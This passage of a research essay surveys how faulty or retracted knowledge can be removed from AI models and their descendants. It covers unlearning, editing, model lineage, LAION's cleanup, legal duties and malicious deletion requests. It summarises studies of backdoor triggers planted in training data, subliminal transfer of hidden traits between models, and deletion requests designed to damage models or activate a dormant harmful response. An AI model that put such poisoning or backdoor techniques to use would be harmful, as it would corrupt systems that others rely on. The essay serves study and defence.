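- In one, a small patch of white pixels marked some of the pictures, all of which carried the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to anything with the patch.
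- In the other, half of the cats carried the label "dog" and half of the dogs the label "cat".

They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the bad pictures to each method. Retraining without the revealed pictures did nothing against the white patch until the share revealed reached about 80%. Only 500 of the 50,000 training pictures were bad, but the few that remained were enough for the model to learn the pattern again. Retraining worked steadily better against the swapped labels as the share rose.

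One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the effect of the patch when given only 10% of the bad pictures, but it also lowered the model's general accuracy by about nine percentage points. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the bad examples than to the rest. This works on the patch because a handful of weights seem to connect it to the wrong label. The method did nothing to fix confusion between cats and dogs, which is spread over many weights.

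*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by how regular an error is. Random mislabelling is irregular, so a missed example teaches the model only one wrong label. A regular error spreads from a few missed examples to everything that shares the pattern. A wrong dose that many pages repeat in similar words is presumably regular, which would make it the kind of error that retraining on a partly cleaned collection handles worst.

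Their own method accepts that the remaining data are dirty and gives the dirt somewhere to go:

1. Add new, untrained units to the network.
2. Apply NPO to the known bad examples, changing only the original part of the network. This step avoids the remaining data, which would bring the error back.
3. Repair the loss of accuracy by training on all the data. Every example uses the whole original part plus its own random selection of the new units, except that the known bad examples all share one selection. NPO continues to keep the error out of the original part, so the error settles in the new units.
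4. Throw the new units away.

When half of the bad pictures were known, the original part of the network gave the planted label to about 10% of the pictures with the trigger, down from 99%. With ten classes, 10% is chance level. The next table shows averages for a small image classifier over three kinds of error and ten shares of the bad data known, from 10% to 100%.

| Method | Corrupted pictures now classified correctly | Accuracy on clean pictures |
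|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| Retraining without the known bad pictures | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |

Retraining, the standard for exact unlearning, comes fourth. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also no longer treats retraining as the standard when part of the error is unknown.

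In one respect, these experiments make the methods look better than they would after a real retraction, because Goel and colleagues reveal a random sample of the bad examples and every example they reveal is bad. In practice, people are more likely to find the documents that cite the paper and to miss paraphrases that don't. Some of the documents they find will also contain sound evidence of their own. All of these results come from image classifiers, where each picture has one right label, so they are weak evidence of what a language model would give in place of a withdrawn dose.

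*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) does not need a forget set. It adds wrong labels to a separate set of pictures, works out which change in the weights corresponds to learning from such labels, and subtracts that change from the model. As a check, it applied the subtraction to models trained on ordinary picture collections with no planted errors, and looked at the first 64 training pictures on which each model stopped agreeing with the label. Many seemed to have wrong or ambiguous labels, but the rest were merely unusual. The subtraction could likewise make a model lose a correct finding that few others resemble.

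### Outdated programming interfaces

Software offers a closer parallel to retraction in language models. Library maintainers regularly withdraw a function and recommend another, but the old one remains in the code that models were trained on. Liu and colleagues started with 145 pairs of withdrawn and replacement functions from eight Python libraries. An earlier study had verified the pairs. They tested eight unlearning methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, using only contexts in which a model suggested the withdrawn function in at least one of five attempts.

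Unlearning lowers the probability of the old function without specifying a replacement, much as a retraction withdraws a claim without supplying another. This suits programming, because a line of code can often continue in several acceptable ways. Liu and colleagues compared unlearning with AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that trains the model to use the recommended replacement. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Coder in contexts the methods had not seen. "Other functions kept" is the share of the model's other suggestions for the same context that still appeared.

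| Method | Withdrawn function | Recommended replacement | Other functions kept | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 | 20.0 | – | 51.8 |
| Training on random answers | 0.1 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.1 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 12.9 | 28.1 | 34.9 | 53.1 |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.7 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

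Gradient difference did best overall. Training on random answers scored best in the first column, but it left a model that could barely program. The retain set for gradient difference consisted of the model's own most frequent suggestions that avoided the withdrawn function, which may be why the model kept so much of its programming ability. A developer who wanted to suppress "40 mg" could build a retain set in the same way, from the model's sound answers about the same drug.

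The results varied widely by library. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder still suggested the withdrawn function in 21.2% of completions for SciPy, a scientific computing library, but in only 2.4% for TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

Functions that a library withdrew after the model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those withdrawn earlier. With gradient difference, StarCoder2 still suggested the later group 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the earlier group, and DeepSeek-Coder 12.2% compared with 1.7%. The later groups had only three and seven functions respectively, so the exact figures may not hold. Liu and colleagues suggest that for the earlier withdrawals, the training data already included the replacements and showed some decline in use of the old functions. A paper retracted after a model's training would likewise be harder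 to remove, because it would appear in the training data as sound work, without a retraction notice.

### Changing one fact

Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a lookup table. In ROME, a well-known method from 2022, an internal vector k represents the subject of a question, and a matrix of weights W turns it into a vector Wk from which later layers read the answer. To make the layer return a new vector v instead, the simplest version of the edit is

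W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other subject k′, the edit adds the same change to the output, multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). A subject whose vector is at right angles to k is unaffected, while one of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to k gets 30% of the change. ROME adjusts the formula to protect the inputs the layer receives most often, but it cannot protect everything, for the same reason that unlearning one entity damages another.

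An edit can successfully change one fact in a model without updating the model's other answers that depend on it. Suppose a model gives Portugal as the country of birth of Marta Silva, an invented engineer, and a developer changes it to Brazil.

| Question | Before | What it should be afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What is her native country? | Portugal | Brazil |
| On which continent was she born? | Europe | South America |
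| What is the capital of the country where she was born? | Lisbon | Brasília |
| Does she share a country of birth with Pelé? | No | Yes |
| What is the capital of Portugal? | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| When was she born? | 1971 | 1971 |
| Who else was born in Portugal? | A list that includes her | The same list without her |
| What is her first language? | Portuguese | Probably still Portuguese |
| In which city was she born? | Lisbon | Not Lisbon, otherwise unknown |
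| What is her citizenship? | Portuguese | Hard to say |

Deleting everything the model inferred from "born in Portugal" would remove the engineer's first language, although being born in Brazil supports the same answer equally well. Changing only the first row would leave Lisbon as the capital of her country of birth, which is now Brazil.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains about 5,000 edits, with questions about what follows from each one and what should stay the same. The leading editing methods of the time failed to change the related answers consistently. A simple method that stated the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged scored best. That makes sense if a model reasons from what it reads but stores its conclusions separately in its weights,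 with no recorded justification connecting "born in Portugal" to "born in Europe".

The 2026 results on programming functions suggest that edits now carry over well to new contexts, but that it is still hard to keep them from damaging a model's other abilities. With AdaLoRA-L, Qwen2.5-Coder used the replacement in 88.0% of completions in the contexts it had trained on and 86.2% in new ones. Yet averaged over the three models, scores on the general coding test fell by about 90%, even though the method changes only the layers that seem most relevant to those functions. The researchers edited dozens of functions at once, and one edit would presumably do less harm. They also did not test whether a model drew further conclusions from an edit, which is what RippleEdits measures.

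### Which answers ought to change

Edits are hard to score on cases like those in the last rows of the Silva table. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the difficulty is general. Editing a model is a form of belief revision, for which philosophers have no agreed rules. An edit can have far-reaching consequences, and most links between facts are probabilistic, so a benchmark cannot simply list the right answers. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own to edit, because it can write in the voice of many different people.

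The right answer after an edit can depend on everything else the model has learned. Suppose 90% of people born in Portugal are Portuguese citizens and 5% of people born in Brazil are. If an edit changes Silva's birthplace from Portugal to Brazil, and the model has no other evidence about her citizenship, its probability that she is Portuguese should drop from 90% to 5%. But suppose the training data also contained a report that she travels on a Portuguese passport, and that such a report is 50 times as likely to appear if she is a citizen as if she is not. The odds then rise from 5 to 95 to 250 to 95, a probability of about 72%. An evaluator who has not seen the report would expect 5% and mark the better answer of 72% as wrong.

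One reply is to test edits where the right answer can be computed. Hase and colleagues do this themselves, using partly artificial data based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Because they control the evidence, they can calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit and measure how far a model falls short. This shows that the problem has a solution when the evidence is specified, but nobody can specify the evidence for a model trained on the open web.

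Another reply is that many consequences are not in doubt. Someone born in Brazil was not born in Europe, whatever her citizenship, and a method that gets this wrong has failed on any theory. RippleEdits is therefore still informative, but a full score on such questions does not prove that the model has revised its beliefs properly.

The objection applies only partly to unlearning, because Triantafillou and colleagues define the right answers as those a model trained without the relevant documents would give. An edit could similarly aim for the answers of a model trained on data in which every mention of Silva's birth is correct. The difficulty would then be deciding which documents belong in that data, including whether to keep the passport report, rather than which answers are right.

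The objection has less force for a retraction than for a correction, because withdrawing the paper supplies no new dose whose consequences the developer must work out. The developer still has to decide which answers have lost their support, but can do much of that using stored justifications or a record of where each document got its figure. Editing "40 mg" to "4 mg" is appropriate only once someone has established the right dose.

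### What unlearning is for

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, argue that researchers have developed these methods without settling whose needs the methods serve. They distinguish three states of a model, ranked from strongest to weakest. In the first, the model never learned a piece of information, or has forgotten it so exactly that it might as well never have learned it. In the second, the model has forgotten the information imperfectly, as after approximate unlearning. In the third, the model still knows the information but doesn't use it, as when a filter blocks certain answers.

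The main example Aslam and colleagues give is close to a retraction. Anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts are taken down before they spread, but a language model has already trained on them and repeats the accusation when anyone asks about him. Dorian wants the accusation removed from the model. Approximate unlearning may leave traces of it, and nobody can assure him that it hasn't. A filter leaves the accusation in the weights. Aslam and colleagues think he could reasonably object even if the filter worked perfectly, just as citizens could object to a state that recorded their movements and promised never to look.

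Developers usually answer that exact removal is too expensive. Aslam and colleagues reply that moral demands extend to whatever an agent is able to do. Nobody can expect a friend to forget an embarrassing evening completely, but a company can retrain a model. Stability AI trained version 2.0 of its image generator without most of the explicit pictures in the earlier data, but kept works that artists had asked it to remove. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the company could have removed those works too and chose not to. They want developers to announce which of the three states they aim for and to justify anything short of the first.

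That example has limited reach, because retraining once for a new version is far easier than retraining for each of thousands of withdrawn papers. A better answer to the critique is that the ranking does not hold for every purpose. Goel and colleagues had already distinguished correction from privacy. Someone who asks for private data to be removed is entitled to have its influence gone, even if the model gets worse, whereas someone who reports an error wants the model to improve and does not mind a remaining trace that doesn't affect its answers. For correction, exact retraining can be less effective than an approximate method. In Schoepf and colleagues' experiments, exact retraining without the known bad pictures corrected 53.6% of the corrupted cases, while an approximate method corrected 81.2%.

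Forgetting may even be the wrong aim. A pharmacist who asks about the withdrawn paper should learn that it gave a dose of 40 mg and that the journal retracted it. A model that had never been trained on the paper could not provide this information, and might accept the figure if the pharmacist pasted it in from an old PDF. In this case the third state, in which the model retains a claim without relying on it, comes closest to the purpose of a retraction, although current filters achieve it unreliably.

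None of this helps Dorian, who has no use for a model that retains the accusation and adds that it was false. His case also suits exact removal unusually well, because the posts are few and nobody copied them. The reply therefore does not undermine Aslam and colleagues' demand that developers state their aim. To meet it, developers removing a retracted paper would have to name the documents the removal covers and state whether the model should still be able to report the retraction.

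## Models and datasets derived from a faulty source

Unlearning repairs only the model it is applied to. By the time a developer has finished, other people may have built new models from the faulty one or published datasets of its answers, and the repair does not change these.

### Four kinds of descent

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it has inherited another model's weights, not just its design or code. That definition covers fine-tuning and merging. But errors also pass between models through text, so anyone tracing an error has to include models produced by distillation or trained on synthetic text.

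Fine-tuning starts with all of the parent model's weights and changes them a little. If the parent gives a dose of 40 mg, the child probably will too, unless its new training data contradict the figure. Some developers train only an adapter, which *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes as a small trainable module added to a frozen base model. This leaves the parent's weights unchanged.

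Merging combines the weights of several finished models without further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give one common recipe as

W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

where B is a base model that all the parents share, Wᵢ is a parent fine-tuned from it, and λᵢ is the share of that parent's changes to include. Suppose one weight is 10 in the base, 14 in a model fine-tuned on the faulty drug table and 8 in a model fine-tuned on sound hospital notes. Taking half of each change gives 10 + 2 − 1 = 11. To withdraw the drug-table model, a developer subtracts its contribution of 2, which leaves 9, exactly what merging without it would have given. Subtracting a training step fails because later steps build on it, but the parts of this kind of merge don't affect one another. The subtraction requires the recipe and the parents' weights, and it doesn't help if the error was already in the base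 or if somebody trained the merged model further.

In distillation, a student model learns from the teacher model's text, or from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, without receiving the teacher's weights. Developers who train on synthetic text may not be trying to imitate the model that wrote it, or even know that a model wrote it. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, describe how an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, after Anthropic accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web and trained on it.

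| Kind of descent | What the new model receives | Usual record | Detectable from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights, slightly changed | Optional field naming the parent | Usually |
| Merging | A mixture of the parents' weights | Optional field, which can name several parents | Often |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs | A mention in the documentation, if any | No |
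| Training on synthetic text | Text, with any errors in it | The name of the dataset, if any | No |

A model can also shape a dataset without writing any of its text. Developers use models to score documents and discard those with low scores, so a faulty filter affects later models through the documents it removed.

Hong and colleagues mapped the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from published reports. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and online AI services, with some ancestors nine steps away. The largest map, for the open model OLMo 3, has 681 items. Maps of closed models are much smaller because their developers disclose less. All but one of the maps include ancestors that nobody had named.

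Checking only a model's direct ancestors can miss a dependency that its developer meant to avoid. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But one of their training stages used questions from a dataset called OpenThoughts3. Some of those questions came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. If the problem had been an error in Llama 3.1, checking only direct ancestors would have missed OLMo 3's dependence on it in the same way. Even a full map of a model's ancestors, though, doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

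### How often the parent is missing

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders name a model's parent but does not require this or verify what they enter. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found usable information about the parent for only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026. In a somewhat smaller collection, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a parent for 29.6% of models and a declared training dataset for 7.1%.

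Most of the models that declare no parent must have one, since Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. Popular models are better documented. The parent was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth and for more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile of downloads.

Even a completed field may be wrong, because users copy it from other models, or it may name a distant ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated from 500 documentation pages checked by hand that fewer than half of the pages with useful information named the immediate parent. Suppose somebody fine-tunes Qwen on the faulty drug table, and fifty people fine-tune that model but list Qwen as the parent. A search for the drug model's descendants would find none of the fifty.

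A warning on a parent model's page may not reach users of the models derived from it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that a parent model's documentation is, on average, about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30% of the derived models' pages contained wording that indicated the page was generated automatically.

Some missing parents can be recovered. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored the parent field, searched the rest of the page for model names, and found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. These models all had a known parent, so the method would presumably do worse on the majority of models, which are undocumented.

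Bin Adil and Aamir's tool instead compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 known base models. In a small test, it found the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and it reported no false matches in 107 other comparisons. For one merged model, it also estimated each parent's share to within 0.011. It gives no verdict in doubtful cases, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent. Like any comparison of weights, it cannot reveal that one model was distilled from another.

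### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When there is neither a record nor a shared set of weights, an investigator can still search the training text for the error. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a case where such a search finds nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models:

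1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and, with the best settings, in 50.4% afterwards.

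A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number lists is w₁ + w₂, its preference for wolves is w₂, and both weights start at 0. Raising the teacher's w₂ to 1 gives it a preference for wolves and changes its number output to 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and trains to match that output moves them equally, so each ends at 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for wolves from numbers alone. In a model that started differently, the number output might depend on w₁ and a third weight unrelated to wolves, and the student would not acquire the preference.

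Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill, counting letters, would transfer. A Qwen student improved after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

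A shared start now seems to strengthen the effect but not to be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small open models called Pythia. They compared students whose teachers preferred a particular animal with control students trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

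| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between different models was more common when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. With this training, a liking for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs.

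Deleting suspicious lines would not reliably remove the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, 40–92% of the effect remained, so the preference was largely in the overall frequencies and not in any single list of numbers. In OLMo models, only 5–36% remained.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the standing instruction used in its training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did observe it when training that way. These experiments show that filtering a teacher's outputs for an error cannot guarantee that the student inherits nothing from the teacher. None of them passed on a specific fact, so they don't show that a student could pick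 up a 40 mg dose from unrelated numbers.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also fail to pass on knowledge that the original model still holds. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only one. It seemed to have lost its Korean, but when they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

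The adjusted model's weights evidently still held some Korean that did not appear in its outputs, and a student model is trained only on the outputs. A developer who needs to remove something has no perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through approximate unlearning. Distillation made the unlearning harder to reverse for all three methods they tried, though it helped less with one method in arithmetic, where the unlearning itself had worked poorly.

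Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. Their method, UNDO, starts instead from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the original to replace. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, which would help greatly when nobody can find every copy of an error. UNDO also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in a larger public model, but it lowered scores on a general exam by 4.88% on average.

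These results are compatible with subliminal learning. A student can learn a tendency that subtly affects its teacher's outputs, but not knowledge that leaves no trace in them. A developer who has removed "40 mg" from a model should therefore check whether it still produces "forty milligrams" before distilling it, because the student would learn that too. UNDO's student also keeps part of its teacher's weights, and subliminal transfer is strongest between models that started from the same weights. Lee and colleagues removed a language, two arithmetic operations and hazardous subjects, so it is still unclear how well UNDO works on a single fact.

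### Two errors and their descendants

Nobody recorded how the scanning error "vegetative electron microscopy" spread, so people had to reconstruct its path. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in a recent paper in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found more papers containing it.

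Researchers at Queensland University of Technology compared language models of different ages and worked out when the phrase entered them. One researcher told Freethink that GPT-3 produces it and older models do not. The team concluded from GPT-3's training data that the phrase probably came through Common Crawl, a free collection of billions of web pages. Many companies train on Common Crawl, which could explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. Two models with the same error may therefore share a source, even if neither was derived from the other.

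Finding the phrase in a paper doesn't prove that the author used a chatbot either. The paper that the chemist flagged in November 2022 was already in print when ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. Attributing every such paper to a language model would misclassify some of them.

The source of the error in the image dataset LAION-5B was known, but the models trained on it were harder to repair than the dataset. LAION-5B was an index of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 19 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links. In its account of the cleaning, LAION (2024) complains that it had learned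 of the report only a day earlier, from the press.

LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers, though many of those links were probably dead by then. People with older copies or derived datasets needed a way to clean them, but publishing the removed links would have given others a guide to illegal images. LAION therefore suggests that they compare their data with the cleaned version and delete the links it no longer contains.

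The cleaned version leaves out about 65 million links, mostly because automatic filters rated them as unsafe, so people who run the comparison can't tell which ones led to illegal images. This deliberate over-retraction removes about 29,000 links for each matched link, but only 1.1% of the dataset. It works only if the people who hold copies choose to run the comparison.

None of this changed the models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of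 models it no longer maintained. Taking a model off a website doesn't delete downloaded copies or models already fine-tuned from it. Runway's explanation also gave people who had downloaded the model no reason to stop using it.

### Legal duties to pass a correction on

The main legal duties of this kind concern personal data, so they could help Dorian, the man falsely accused of fraud, but would not cover a wrong drug dose. In the European Union, these duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data.

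Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller that corrects, erases or restricts personal data must inform every recipient to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A recipient that then corrects or erases its own copy under the same rules must inform its own recipients, but the notices stop at the first recipient that fails to act or kept no list of where it sent the data.

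Article 17(2) applies when a controller has to erase personal data it has made public. The controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person the data is about wants them to erase links and copies. This duty can extend to notifying people the controller never dealt with, such as a developer who collected the page from the web. But it applies only to erasure, so correcting a false statement on a public page does not trigger it.

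Neither article mentions trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered them in its Opinion 28/2024. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* sets out the three situations it covers, all involving a model that somebody trained on unlawfully processed personal data:

- The same controller deploys the model, and personal data remain in it. The original breach may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the purposes of each.
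- A different controller deploys it. The Board expects that controller to have made appropriate checks on how the developer obtained the data.
- Somebody anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. If the later use involves no personal data, the original breach does not affect whether that use is lawful.

Authorities may order a developer to erase the unlawful data, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and authorities can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead (Fox Rothschild, 2024). A company that builds on someone else's model may therefore have to answer for how that model was made, but the Opinion doesn't require the original developer to find every model derived from its own.

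In some settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models along with the data. Mintz (2024) quotes an order about illegally collected Facebook data, which covered any algorithms originating "in whole or in part" from that data. In January 2021, the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum ninety days to delete models it had developed with illegally collected user data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted them.

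The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" sets a lineage test, so a model developed with the data must be deleted even if the data made no difference to it. The Board's third situation depends instead on what remains in the model. The FTC's rule would require too much deletion if its only aim were to correct errors, but deletion also keeps a company from profiting from data it should not have had. Because an order binds only the company it names, a customer who had already downloaded one of Everalbum's models, or a rival who had trained on its outputs, would not have had to delete anything under that order.

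Such orders may become rarer. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures", and *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that the agency might abandon them. But the FTC was still ordering companies to delete data that June, when it told an education company to delete data it did not need, keep less in future and improve its security after a breach exposed information on more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

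## False and malicious retractions

If a program automatically withdraws everything that depends on a retracted source, anyone who can issue a retraction can remove all of it. Someone who cannot add a false claim to the pharmacy's records may still be able to remove true ones, and a single retraction notice against a widely used source can remove many at once. A publisher that issues a retraction by honest mistake can do the same damage.

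### One source and twelve dependents

Suppose the pharmacy receives a notice that the manufacturer has withdrawn its label for the drug. Twelve stored conclusions depend on the label. Conclusions 1 to 6 follow from it directly, and each supports one more: 7 follows from 1, 8 from 2, and so on up to 12, which follows from 6. A drug handbook separately supports conclusions 1, 2, 3 and 10. Checking the notice with the manufacturer takes two days, and the pharmacy can respond in three ways in the meantime:

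- Immediate withdrawal takes all twelve conclusions out of use.
- A hold leaves all twelve in use until the check is complete.
- Re-derivation takes out all twelve, then at once restores those with other support. The handbook brings back 1, 2 and 3, which bring back 7, 8 and 9. It also brings back 10. Conclusions 4, 5, 6, 11 and 12 stay out.

| Response during the two days | False notice: sound conclusions out of use | Genuine notice: supported conclusions out of use | Genuine notice: unsupported conclusions in use |
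|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate withdrawal | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Re-derivation | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Re-derivation does at least as well as immediate withdrawal in every column if the handbook is independent of the label. If the handbook's editors copied the label, a genuine notice should remove all twelve conclusions, but re-derivation would wrongly keep seven. An attacker who can also forge a notice against the handbook can remove all twelve.

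The choice between a hold and re-derivation depends on how likely the notice is to be false and how much harm each mistake does. Let q be the probability that the notice is false, a the daily harm from using an unsupported conclusion, and b the daily harm from lacking a sound one. The expected daily harm is 5(1 − q)a with a hold and 5qb with re-derivation, so a hold is better only if q is greater than a/(a + b). If the two harms are equal, a hold is better only if the notice is more likely false than genuine. If using an unsupported conclusion is nine times as harmful as lacking a sound one, q must exceed 90%.

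### Deletion requests that damage trained models

Developers who remove data from models on request face a similar problem. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on image classifiers.

Removing one entity from a language model can degrade the model's knowledge of others, so Li and colleagues tested whether somebody could cause this damage on purpose with valid removal requests. They used two language models, two unlearning methods and three subject areas, including medicine, and scored the models' knowledge of each entity from 0 to 1. Requests chosen to harm particular entities without naming them lowered those entities' scores by an average of 0.331, and one damaged model described Australia as a science fiction film. Random requests of the same size lowered the scores by 0.052.

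Their defence looks for entities at risk before the removal and retrains the model on them afterwards. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack lowered the targeted entities' average score from 0.84 to 0.42, and the defence raised it back to 0.78. But the defence also raised the score of the entities the developer was supposed to remove, from 0.40 to 0.56. A developer who used this defence when removing a wrong dose might bring some of it back.

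Malicious deletion requests can damage a model even when it is retrained from scratch. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier on 25,000 small photographs and retrained it as requesters deleted 9,000 of them. Accuracy started at about 88% and fell to 83.2% when the deletions were random. It fell to 62.7% when the requesters tried to do as much damage as possible and could revise their choices after each round.

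They also use a simple theoretical model to show why coordination helps requesters. The data contain two groups of examples, equally large on average, and the trained model loses what it learned about a group only when every example of it is deleted. The requesters may delete up to half the expected total. At least one group is small enough to delete entirely about three-quarters of the time, so requesters who know the group sizes succeed that often, while those who have to guess succeed only half the time.

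Cianfarani and Cohen suggest replacing the deleted data with new data of the same kind, but they did not test this or any other defence. Their result also matters for honest retractions, because retracted papers are not a random sample of the literature. If a publisher withdraws hundreds of papers from one small field, a model retrained without them could perform worse than if the same number of papers had been withdrawn at random.

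Deletion can also activate harmful training data that had no visible effect before. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers whose training data included two kinds of planted record. One kind taught the model a hidden harmful response and the other suppressed it. When the developer deleted some of the suppressing records, the response rate rose from 12.7% of attempts to 87.9%. With sharded retraining, an exact method, the rate rose from 8.9% to 89.0%.

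Checking labels or ownership would not have stopped this attack, because every planted record was correctly labelled and the requester had supplied the deleted records. The study proposes no defence of its own. It tested pruning, which removes parts of the network that ordinary pictures rarely activate, but this eliminated the harmful response only when it also greatly reduced accuracy.

Something similar could happen without an attacker. Articles that explain why "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense may help keep a model from using the phrase. A developer who deleted those articles and missed some of the papers that use the phrase could make the error more common.

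Other studies find damage that a test of accuracy would miss:

- *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends harmful requests to models that write out their reasoning, and aims to change both the reasoning and the answer.
- Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that for some tasks, deletion requests can reveal almost all the remaining data, even with perfect retraining. They propose a stricter definition of security that protects the people who did not ask for deletion.
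- *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) distorts how confident a model is in its predictions while leaving the predictions themselves unchanged.

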